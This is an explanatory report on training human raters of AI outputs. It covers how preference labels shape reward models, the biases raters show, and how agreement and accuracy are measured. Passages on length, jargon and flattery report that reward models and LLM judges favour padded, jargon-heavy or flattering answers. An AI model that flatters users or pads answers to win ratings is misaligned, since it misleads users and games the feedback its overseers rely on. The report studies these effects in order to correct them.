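# Training human raters of AI outputs to recognise and correct their own biases

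## How human ratings train AI systems

A large language model first learns from an enormous body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A model with only this training makes a poor assistant because it will continue almost any text it is given, including false or abusive text. So the companies behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models further, partly on people's opinions. They pay workers, called raters, to read a model's answers and judge which of two is better, how good each one is, or whether one is unsafe. The research literature often calls raters "annotators" or "labelers".

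A model trained on human ratings can learn the raters' biases. Rater training tries to reduce those biases in the raters themselves. It may teach raters a common standard, warn them about typical errors, show them their own rating record, or bring them together to discuss cases. Employers, examination boards and medical schools used all these methods long before anyone rated AI outputs, and much of the evidence on the methods comes from those institutions.

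### From one click to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people rank outputs. Developers then combine the rankings where several people judged the same output, train a reward model on the result, and use that model to train the assistant.

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the model produces two answers. One gives three short steps. The other gives the same steps plus a paragraph on why wine stains and a warning about bleach. A rater reads the question and both answers and clicks the longer one, and that click is a preference label.

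The screens that raters see differ between companies. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba to find out how they collect such labels. For InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI showed raters between four and nine answers and asked them to rank them. A ranking of K answers gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so a rater who orders nine answers supplies up to 36 labels, depending on how many ties OpenAI dropped. In the same year, Anthropic's raters chatted with the model and chose one of two candidate replies at each turn to continue the conversation.

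Raters often also record how strongly they prefer an answer, but developers discard most of that detail. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale, which the developers reduced to a binary signal before training the reward model, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also dropped the comparisons with the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight. Meta kept more of the detail for its Llama 2 model, using four degrees of preference to push the reward model's scores further apart where the rater had seen a large difference.

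Developers collect many comparisons in which a rater chose one answer over another. Anthropic published roughly 160,000 comparisons from its 2022 project, and Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until the answers raters chose tend to get higher numbers than the ones they rejected. The assistant then answers a new set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers in place of the rater, and the training procedure changes the assistant's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

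The label doesn't record why the rater chose an answer. One rater may have picked the longer carpet answer because its bleach warning could save the carpet, and another because a long answer looks careful, but both choices produce the same label. If enough raters have the second motive, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. The label is also only relative. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need only be better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong.

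Developers vary nearly every part of this process. Some ask raters for an absolute score, say from 1 to 5, and then pair the top answer with a lower-scoring one. Many consumer products collect a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Some developers give raters a rubric, a written list of qualities to judge; Alibaba's list for Qwen 2.5 had truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance, harmlessness and "debiasing". Meta's raters for Llama 2 also marked whether both answers, one or neither was safe. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the pairs, without a reward model. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a language model produces the preference labels instead of a human rater, sometimes by applying written principles.

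### Where people still do the rating

AI feedback has replaced much of the work of human raters. Meta's report on Llama 3, as Chalkidis quotes it, describes most of the training data as "model-generated". In some domains, such as mathematics, nobody needs to judge the answers, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct and pair it with an incorrect one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes a training set of 1.25 million prompts built without human raters. The researchers still needed human raters to rank candidate outputs by quality, and they used those rankings to test their reward model.

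The large companies also still use human preference labels in training. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, as does a July 2026 summary of Gemini's training data (Google, 2026). Anthropic writes in the system card for Claude Opus 5, from the same month, that workers hired through data work platforms help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave). These one-line disclosures give no quantities, so they show that people still rate outputs but not how much the ratings influence training. Lambert, in a text updated in 2026, judges that nobody outside the companies knows the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models.

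### Who the raters are and how companies prepare them

Published information about raters is mostly old. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States. Three quarters were under 35, and about 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. Anthropic's raters in 2022 were all based in the United States, and 68% were white. Anthropic at first recruited them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks. Chalkidis found almost no such information in later reports. Lambert writes that professional workforces now produce the data for the most popular models. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning* (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), a course for survey researchers, lists three groups of raters: crowdworkers, domain experts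 such as doctors and lawyers, and researchers with their graduate students.

Preparation usually starts with screening. OpenAI compared applicants' rankings and sensitive-content flags with those of its own researchers and set a soft cut-off at 75% agreement. In 2022, Anthropic instead chose the most prolific workers and did not filter them by agreement, hoping that a varied crowd would make up for lighter checking. After screening, raters receive written instructions, which can be long and cover many corner cases. Some projects then require raters to pass a qualification test, a small batch of items with known answers, before starting. Others mix such items into the real work as hidden controls, or have an expert review finished batches and send raters comments.

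*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets. Among the roughly 300 that reported manual labelling, 18% mentioned training the raters, 18% a qualification test, 9% control questions and 8% feedback to raters. About half (52%) mentioned no selection, training or management of raters. These figures are a weak guide to what an AI company does today, because they cover text datasets in general, up to 2022, and a team may train its raters without reporting it. But Eckman and colleagues describe much the same practice in 2026. In what they call "common practice", raters receive a PDF of instructions and start production work immediately, with no questions or feedback, and quality checks come after the data are collected. In the "better practice" they recommend, raters flag ambiguities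 early, pass a test set before they start, and have their agreement monitored live as they work.

Commercial contracts allow some learning on the job. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, in which the buyer and raters spend the first weeks reaching a shared understanding of the task and the buyer is expected to discard more of the early data. Of the sources in this report, *PLLuM* (2025), from a Polish project, describes the most thorough preparation. Raters completed a compulsory practice phase before any real rating, received individual reports on their errors, and discussed edge cases in group debriefings. Only staff with extra training in ethics and safety handled the toxic and controversial prompts. The project credits these measures with laying the foundation for high agreement among its raters, though high agreement does not establish that the ratings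 were accurate.

### Bias, noise, agreement and accuracy

Four friends lift a 20-kilogram suitcase and guess its weight. They guess 17, 19, 21 and 23 kilograms. Every guess is wrong, but some are too high and others too low, and their average is exactly 20. This kind of error is called noise, and averaging more guesses reduces it.

If the suitcase has a thin handle that cuts into the hand, the friends guess 24, 24, 25 and 25 kilos. Asking a thousand more friends with the same sore fingers would not change the average. Error in a consistent direction is called bias, and this bias is shared because it affects everyone the same way. A friend can also have a private bias, such as guessing three kilos high on every suitcase. Agreement is how close the guesses are to each other, while accuracy is how close they are to the weight on the check-in scale. With the bad handle, the friends agree more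 than before but are less accurate.

Klie and colleagues make the same point about datasets. High agreement shows that a labelling process is consistent, which is necessary for good labels but not sufficient. Low agreement does not prove that the labels are bad either, since some questions have no single right answer.

Noise and bias are hard to separate in real ratings. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues examined raters who gave inconsistent answers in two RLHF datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Excluding the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Having fewer votes per prompt would by itself cause some reversals. But the inconsistent answers were also skewed in a particular direction, so adding more raters would not have averaged them out. Ghafouri and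 colleagues conclude, more radically, that many such answers are made up on the spot because someone asked, and don't reflect preferences at all.

### Correct towards what?

In the suitcase example, nobody could tell the accurate friends from the biased ones without the check-in scale. Many ratings of AI outputs have no equivalent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too wordy. A rater who always prefers the short answer may be biased towards brevity, or she may just like short answers. To correct her, a trainer needs a standard that she has missed, and the right standard depends on what she is there to do.

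Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. In the first, extension, raters stand in for the system's designers, who do not have time to judge every case themselves. A rater should answer as the designers would, and when they disagree, the designers have no reason to defer to the rater. InstructGPT fits this description, since OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. In the second role, evidence, raters tell the designers something they do not already know, either about a fact, such as whether a drug dose is correct, or about what a community believes, such as whether people find a joke offensive. In the third, authority, the designers agree to let a random or representative sample of the public make a decision. These raters' judgment counts because of who they are, much as a jury's verdict binds people who would have voted otherwise.

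Suppose a company's policy lets its assistant quote offensive words from a song when a user asks about the lyrics, and one rater marks every such answer as unacceptable. If her job is to extend the designers' judgment, she is making an error. The company can easily deal with it by showing her the policy and some worked examples, then taking her off the project if she goes on as before. But if the company recruited her as part of a representative panel to settle what the assistant may quote, her rating is a vote. Nobody can correct it by pointing to the policy, because the policy is what the panel is deciding. Coyne allows that a vote must still express a reasonable view of the matter, and hers plainly does. If the company trains her to vote differently anyway, it will be presenting its own opinion as the public's.

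The rater falls somewhere in between as a source of evidence, and what her answer shows depends on how the question is worded. If she is asked whether most people would object to the quotation, she can be wrong, and a survey could show it. Her answer is a data point if she is asked for her own reaction as one member of a sample.

Much of rater training consists of measures that Coyne thinks are incompatible with authority. Choosing raters for their agreement with the designers, calibrating them with worked examples and overriding them when they deviate all suppress the independence that gave their votes any standing. He would also stop using reference ratings and agreement statistics to check raters who represent the public.

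Few projects tell raters which role they have. OpenAI's instructions asked raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", which a rater could reasonably take as a question about company policy, her own view or community standards. Coyne suggests that this confusion may explain part of the low agreement between raters in the field. If so, some apparent rater error is caused by the instructions, and training raters about bias would not fix it.

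Coyne would split the work by type of question. On tone and style, raters would follow the designers' judgment, since it is their product. Questions about drug doses need evidence from people who know about drugs, and questions about offensiveness need evidence of what the community thinks. He would give a representative panel authority over politically charged refusals, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election, even though that question has a factual answer. Separate pipelines cost more, and Coyne leaves open how to weigh their results when they conflict. He also acknowledges that raters with authority may not be independent, because they work for the company, but answers that governments set up independent agencies and then keep their distance. A company could in principle do the same, but forty contractors screened for agreement with the researchers are not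 an independent body. Most of the raters described above are realistically extending the designers' judgment or providing evidence, and in both roles a trainer has a standard to correct them towards.

Some deviations are errors in any role. A rater who clicks whichever answer appears first has expressed no view of either answer, so even a member of a representative panel loses nothing by unlearning the habit. It is an error by the standard of her own considered judgment. In principle, training to correct such errors suits all three roles. In practice, a trainer needs examples to demonstrate the effect, and it is hard to choose them without revealing to raters which answers the designers like.

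## The biases found in ratings of AI outputs

An answer's style, the layout of the task, and the rater's own attitudes and state of mind can all sway ratings. Some raters have no opinion of an answer and give a score only because the task requires one. Researchers have measured some of these effects far better than others. The best-known bias, a preference for long answers, may be more of a fault in reward models than in people.

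### Length, lists, jargon and flattery

A preference label doesn't show why a rater chose the longer answer, so ordinary labels are poor evidence of length bias. To avoid this problem, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer them. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to make it longer without changing anything else, and shortened the long version. Raters compared the long version with the shortened one, so both had been rewritten. The team built similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness.

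Three workers from Prolific, an online pool of research participants, judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided. People chose the padded answer in 33.7% of pairs and the jargon-heavy one in 20.9%. Four reward models, judging the same kinds of pairs, chose the padded answer 60.1% of the time on average and the jargon-heavy one 47.5%. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often, but a preference for lists is a bias only if prose would have served the reader better.

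To test flattery, the team used questions that already contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. The flattering answer validated the user's view and echoed their wording. People picked it about half the time, and the reward models slightly less often. Three commercial language models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded) picked it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs.

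That result seems to conflict with an earlier one. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) report in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Both findings could be true. GPT-4o had instructions not to overdo the flattery, so its rewrites may have changed an answer's tone more than its verdict, and raters may care more about the verdict.

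The evidence on vagueness is the weakest of the five. The questions were about research on language technology, so the researchers judged those pairs themselves, knowing what they were looking for. They preferred specific answers far more often than the reward models did.

People did well in this experiment, but they worked under unusually favourable conditions. They had to justify each choice in writing, and none could judge more than three pairs per feature. Each feature had only about 90 usable pairs, so the human percentages are uncertain by around ten points. The workers also disagreed a lot, which the majority votes don't show. For length, the team's agreement score implies that all three workers agreed on only about one pair in six.

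Raters appear more biased in ordinary labels than in the experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, which they treat as human choices. Where only one of the two answers was a list, raters chose the list 65.5% of the time. Where only one contained jargon, they chose that answer 54.4% of the time, although people in the experiment mostly rejected jargon. The researchers suggest that isolating a feature makes it easier to notice. If they are right, people dislike empty jargon once they notice it, which is encouraging for training. But jargon may also accompany better answers in ordinary data, in which case some of these choices were correct and there is less bias to remove.

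### Suggested answers and the cost of correcting them

Many projects show raters a machine's answer and ask them to check it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 American crowdworkers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure presented as extracted by an AI, and the worker had to decide whether it was right. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and planted errors in some. Experts had already established the correct values, so the researchers could mark every decision.

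Half the workers had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the other half only had to mark it as incorrect. The workers who had to type rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the others, but the two groups were equally accurate after adjustment for workers' characteristics and time on the task.

Beck and colleagues' figures support only the claim that the extra effort changed which errors people made, without making them less accurate. The researchers go further and present this as a mental short cut that harms the work. A change in the kind of error can still matter a great deal. If a safety project required a written reason only when a rater marked an answer as unsafe, the extra effort would push all its raters towards "safe", and averaging their ratings would not remove that bias.

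The experiment also tested whether early impressions affected later judgments. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they handled the remaining seven. A bonus of 75 pence for the most accurate tenth of workers also made no meaningful difference.

The study could not measure how strongly suggestions anchor raters, or pull their judgments towards the suggested answer, because no group worked without suggestions. Workers seem to have missed errors at least partly because they didn't know the rules. They caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that could be spotted only by applying the definitions in the instructions. On one table, just 21% of workers accepted a correct suggestion that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know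 the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. These workers needed to learn the rules, and a warning about anchoring would do little for them.

Suggestions also make agreement between raters a less reliable check on quality, because two raters who accept the same wrong figure will agree. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which raters who worked from suggestions made more systematic errors, while those without them made more random ones.

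The order of items may matter too. The same team had found in earlier work that order affects labels, but they could not examine it this time because their software had not recorded the order in which each worker saw the tables. Workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on later ones, which could mean that they were learning the task or taking less care.

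A developer can test for order effects by showing raters the same pair of answers twice, with the positions swapped, and counting how often they choose the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues define this test but did not run it. Neither team therefore measures whether raters favour the answer that comes first, which is a common concern.

### Attitudes, severity, halo and distress

A week before the emissions task, Beck and colleagues surveyed a group of workers about their attitudes to AI and automation, and 1,230 of them went on to do the task. Workers with a more favourable view of AI accepted more wrong suggestions. Sceptics rejected more correct suggestions, but they caught enough extra errors to be more accurate overall. The pattern held after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

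The researchers could not assign attitudes at random in this part of the study, so something that goes along with scepticism, such as a habit of checking, may explain the result. Still, the workers who had not taken the survey performed much like the enthusiasts, and a project that recruited without asking about attitudes would get workers like these. The researchers also worry that AI developers, who tend to like AI, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems.

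Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise research showing that raters' beliefs and identities affect which messages they label as toxic, and that language datasets align more closely with the views of Western, white, college-educated and younger people. A project studying what different communities find offensive should keep these differences in its ratings.

Severity and halo are familiar from workplace appraisals and examinations. A severe rater scores everything lower than colleagues do. This distorts absolute scores but matters much less in comparisons, because a rater who takes two points off every answer still picks the same winner. Halo means that one impression affects every score. A rater who likes the fluent prose of an answer about cleaning a wool carpet might also give it top marks for accuracy, without checking whether the bleach it recommends is safe on wool. Halo can't be detected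 from a single preference label, and it is hard to prove even when raters score each quality separately, because an answer with high marks throughout may just be good.

Fatigue and distress might also change ratings, but there is little evidence for this. Beck and colleagues acknowledge that the ten-table task was probably too short to show fatigue. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. Their paper contains predictions, a method for measuring this comforting style in model outputs and a plan for a pilot study, but it has no data from raters and its numbers are illustrative.

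If strain makes raters more likely to choose the comforting answer, it would bias the overall ratings even when only some raters are strained. If a fraction *f* of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by *δ*, the overall preference for that answer rises by *f* × *δ*. For example, if a fifth of labels come from strained raters and *δ* is 15 percentage points, the overall preference rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions does not shrink this shift.

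Shared working conditions would also make the result look more certain than it is. In the paper's hypothetical example, 1,000 raters work in teams of 200, and the judgments of teammates have a correlation of 0.1. A standard formula from survey statistics divides the number of raters by 1 + (200 − 1) × 0.1, or 20.9, so the 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. A developer who treated all 1,000 as independent would be far too confident in a biased average.

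Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers see large amounts of violent and abusive material with little support. Some of those workers may also rank AI answers, and ranking can itself involve prompts about suicide or abuse, but there is little direct evidence about people who do this work. To test properly whether strain changes their ratings, researchers would need records of what each rater saw and when, which AI companies keep private. The planned pilot would look only at the outputs of a family of open models trained with preference ratings from GPT-4o, so, as its authors say, it could not show whether strain changes human ratings.

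### Ratings with no settled preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same policy question months apart often gave what amounted to random answers. Many seemed to have made up an opinion to be cooperative. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for the same pattern in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, in which they scored prompts from 0 to 100 for harm.

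Researchers found 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which a rater gave the same reply, from the same model to the same prompt, scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to a chatbot that answered "Hello" with a friendly greeting and an offer of help. The researchers judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of the 44 cases. In another 14, the rater seemed to have formed a judgment on the spot from whatever stood out. For example, one person scored a chatbot's noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and then 54, and may have seen it first as balanced and then as evasive. The researchers attributed four cases to confusion or inattention, and one to a real but unsettled view.

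These categories depend on the researchers' reading of each case. The researchers matched the prompt, the reply and the model, but do not say that they matched the rest of the conversation, and the same reply can deserve different scores at different points in a chat. The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. Their main analysis found scores at least 15 points apart in 136 of 683 near-identical PRISM pairs (20%), while a check in the appendix, with a much larger pool of pairs, found 55%.

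Researchers used PluriHarms to test the effect of wording. Two of its prompts asked, in different words, for a way to increase a nuclear reactor's power while overriding its safety systems. One rater scored one prompt 100 and the other 0. Another two prompts each gave a professional reason for asking how to find weaknesses in an app by taking its code apart. For each pair, more than a fifth of raters gave the two prompts scores over 30 points apart.

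The app prompts averaged 48 and 49, so the individual swings had cancelled out and were mostly noise. But the reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65. That looks like a shared bias from the wording, which more raters would not remove. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the analysis covered only seven pairs of prompts and a single researcher decided which ones were equivalent.

A developer might respond by dropping inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this shifts harm scores by 13 points, but that figure is the gap between raters with below-median inconsistency, who gave higher scores, and those above the median. If both halves supplied equally many ratings, dropping the less consistent half would raise the average by only six or seven points.

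The researchers also do not explain how their figure of 18.6% for reversed majority verdicts follows from the counts in their simulation. The simulation drew five raters at random for each prompt. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent ones did.

Their measure of inconsistency for this analysis also has a weakness. They sorted prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated how much each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random sets of that rater's scores. A rater who gives 95 to every prompt about self-harm can therefore look more consistent than one who does the job better by distinguishing a question about avoiding risks from a request for methods. Part of the 13-point gap may reflect strictness instead of reliability. Filtering would then remove the more permissive raters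 and make the developer's policy stricter without anyone having decided to do so.

Screening raters in advance is unlikely to help, because age, politics, psychological traits and other characteristics explained almost none of the inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear whether filtering improves a reward model.

### What a rater could notice alone

None of these studies tested which biases raters notice in themselves, but how each bias arises suggests which ones they can notice. A rater can see that an answer opens with a compliment or stretches one point over three paragraphs. She may realise that she is tired, or that she accepted a figure to avoid typing a new one, though people generally spot such lapses more easily in others. She may also know that she has no opinion about a greeting, but this is useful only if the form lets her say so.

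A rater can't tell how severe she is without seeing how colleagues scored the same answers. She also can't tell whether she is inconsistent without her earlier scores, which she has probably forgotten. A project can check her consistency by repeating some items, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. Detecting the effects of order and wording also requires planned comparisons, because a rater normally sees only one version of each item.

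A mild bias that everyone shares is the hardest to notice. In ordinary labels, for example, raters chose jargon 54.4% of the time. A rater with that tendency could give a sensible reason for each choice, and colleagues with the same tendency would agree with her.

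## How agreement, accuracy and bias are measured

Agreement can't expose a bias that raters share, but it is still the usual check on their work. Klie and colleagues examined roughly 300 papers with manual labelling. About half reported how much raters agreed, and only 18% estimated how many labels were wrong. Agreement is easier to measure because it requires only two raters labelling the same items, whereas measuring an error rate requires someone who knows the right answers.

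### Four measures of agreement

Percent agreement is the number of items on which two raters gave the same label, divided by the number they both labelled. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two observers, Meg and Owen, label ten items 0 or 1. If 1 means "unsafe", Meg marks two items as unsafe and Owen marks four. Their labels match on six items, so their agreement is 60%. But because both mostly answer "safe", they would often match even if they never read the items. The main weakness of percent agreement is that it doesn't correct for these chance matches.

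Cohen's kappa subtracts the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses each label. If Meg marked 20% of items as unsafe at random and Owen 40%, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.6, or 56% of items. They actually agreed on 60%, so their kappa is (0.60 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56), or 0.09. This means their agreement is 9% of the way from chance (a kappa of 0) to perfect (a kappa of 1).

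Kappa's main weakness is that it depends heavily on how common each label is. Suppose two raters check 100 answers and each marks five as unsafe, with only two in common. They agree on 94 answers, yet their kappa is just 0.37. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) warns that such lopsided labels are common in safety evaluation, so it reports percent agreement alongside the chance-corrected figures. The low kappa also reflects real disagreement, since the raters agreed on only two of the eight answers that either of them flagged.

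Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that kappa can be higher when raters differ systematically. If two raters each mark half of the answers as unsafe and agree on 60%, their kappa is 0.20. If one marks 30% and the other 70%, the same 60% agreement gives a kappa of 0.31, because these raters would agree less often by chance. The arithmetic supports the objection, although Krippendorff was promoting his own measure.

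His measure, Krippendorff's alpha, starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha estimates chance disagreement from everyone's pooled labels. Meg and Owen's pool holds 14 zeros and six ones, and two labels drawn from it at random would differ 44% of the time. They actually differ 40% of the time, which gives an alpha of 0.095. Alpha is more useful in larger projects because it works for any number of raters, allows for missing ratings, and can count small disagreements as less serious than large ones. Hayes and Krippendorff had five people rate the tone of 40 newspaper articles on a four-point scale. Alpha was 0.76 when they took the size of disagreements into account and 0.48 when they did not, because most disagreements were only one step apart.

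Alpha's main weakness for training raters is that it mixes differences in severity with differences in judgment. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), four raters scored creative proposals from teams, and their average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. Alpha was close to zero, but the correlations between raters' scores were 0.35 to 0.55, so the raters partly agreed about which teams were better. Every rater scored every submission, so the differences in severity cancelled out in comparisons between teams.

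The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

The main weakness of the ICC is that it depends on how much the items differ. If the variance between items is 4 and the error variance is 1, the ICC is 0.8. If the same rater scores more similar items, with a variance of 1, the ICC falls to 0.5, although she is rating as well as before. A trainer could raise the ICC just by choosing test items that differ more.

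Researchers also have to say whether an ICC describes one rater or the average of several. Averaging the scores of *k* raters divides the error variance by *k*, so an ICC of 0.5 for one rater becomes 0.9 for the average of nine. *SUST Bangla Emotional Speech Corpus (SUBESCO)* reports 0.75 for a single rater and 0.99 for the average, both from the same ratings of emotional speech recordings in Bangla. A developer who will use averaged ratings needs the ICC for the average, while a trainer who wants to know whether individuals have improved needs the one for a single rater.

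Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in severity between raters, and others count them as error. If one rater gives four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 4, 5, 6 and 7, the "consistency" ICC is 1 and the "absolute agreement" ICC is 0.45. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both because a gap between them reveals systematic error, though only error that differs between raters. A shared preference for long answers can even raise the ICC, because the extra points for length look like real differences between the answers.

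### What counts as enough agreement

Krippendorff considered an alpha of at least 0.8 reliable and one between 0.667 and 0.8 good enough only for tentative conclusions. Klie and colleagues note that he later called 0.8 the absolute minimum and recommended 0.9. Others have relaxed the rule. For example, *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, describes anything above 0.67 as conventionally acceptable.

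For kappa, many researchers use labels that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". McHugh's stricter scheme, which *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* summarises, calls nearly the same range "moderate". For the ICC, *Literature review of stroke assessment for upper-extremity physical function* follows Koo and Li's guideline, which rates values below 0.5 as poor, 0.5 to 0.75 as moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 as good, and above 0.9 as excellent.

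All of these thresholds are conventions. Landis and Koch said so themselves, according to *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, and Klie and colleagues find no theoretical basis for any of them. Even experienced professionals, such as psychiatrists making diagnoses, don't always reach them. A sensible target depends on how hard the task is and how much harm a wrong label would do.

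### Why a rise in agreement can mislead

Suppose an expert has established which answer is better in each of 100 pairs, and the longer answer is better in 60 of them. The project shuffles the answers so that the longer one is equally likely to appear on the left or the right, and raters click "left" or "right".

One group of raters always picks the longer answer, so their choices are identical and their kappa is 1. Chance agreement is 50% because they pick each side about half the time. They are right in 60 pairs.

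The other raters read carefully. Each is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two of them agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), so they agree 68% of the time. Chance agreement is again 50%, so their kappa is 0.18 / 0.50, or 0.36.

| | Always pick the longer answer | Read carefully |
|---|---|---|
| One rater is right | 60% | 80% |
| Two raters agree | 100% | 68% |
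| Cohen's kappa | 1 | 0.36 |
| A majority of three is right | 60% | 90% |

A majority vote helps the careful raters but not the biased ones, who all vote the same way. If three careful raters make errors independently, all three are right 51.2% of the time and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time, so the majority is right in about 90% of pairs. In practice, careful raters tend to make mistakes on the same difficult pairs, so voting would help them less than this.

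Suppose the careful raters take a training course that praises thorough answers, and they start using length as a shortcut. Their kappa rises from 0.36 to 1, but their accuracy falls from 80% to 60%. If the project measured only agreement, the course would look like a success. Klie and colleagues cite a 2011 review by Bayerl and Paul, which found that more intensive training is associated with higher agreement. That finding doesn't show whether the trained raters were right more often.

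Agreement can also mislead a project about individual raters. One way to monitor raters is to compare each with the majority. If two biased raters work with one careful rater, the majority always chooses the longer answer, and the careful rater matches it in only 56 of the 100 pairs. The project might then retrain or dismiss its only careful rater. More elaborate methods of combining labels estimate each rater's reliability and weight the votes accordingly, but without some known answers, they can also overestimate the reliability of raters who share a bias.

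### Finding the bias

The most direct check is to mix in reference items, whose correct answers the project already knows. Raters' scores on these items need to be broken down by whether the longer answer is the better one, because an overall score can hide a bias towards length. In the worked example, the biased raters are right in every pair where the longer answer is better and wrong in every other pair, while the careful raters are right 80% of the time in both kinds of pair. If the longer answer were correct in nine out of ten reference items, the biased raters would score 90% overall and the careful ones 80%. A project can prevent this by including equal numbers of each kind. Errors in the reference ratings are harder to prevent, and if the experts who set them also favour long answers, biased raters will score higher than they should.

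Counting how often a rater picks the longer answer isn't enough to measure length bias. In the example, a perfect rater would pick it 60 times and a careful one about 56 times, so the perfect rater would look more biased.

Matched pairs, such as Bharadwaj and colleagues' padded and shortened answers, let a project measure a bias without an expert to say which answer is correct, because the two answers differ in only one feature. If padding adds nothing, a rater has no good reason to choose the padded answer. Such pairs are hard to make, because a rewrite that makes an answer longer may also make it clearer, and then some of the apparent bias is good judgment.

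The swap test for order effects uses the cleanest matched pairs, because only the order of the answers changes. Suppose a rater sees 50 pairs in both orders and picks a different answer the second time in 16 of them. If she chose the left side both times in eight of those pairs and the right side both times in the other eight, her changes look like noise. If she chose the left side both times in all 16, she has a bias towards the left.

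Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran such swaps on 21 language models acting as judges. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts when they judged the same items again, with a reliability above 0.95. But the rates at which they picked the first answer were 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge. People may behave differently, but their ratings can also be consistent and biased, as when a rater always picks the answer on the left.

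There is a little evidence about position bias in people. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students compare 720 pairs of answers from Anthropic's published data. The students chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, with no preference in the rest. They also scored each answer on its own, and the answers that came first in the pairs got slightly higher scores. The researchers therefore attributed the gap to quality. They did not swap the answers' positions, so a small position bias is still possible.

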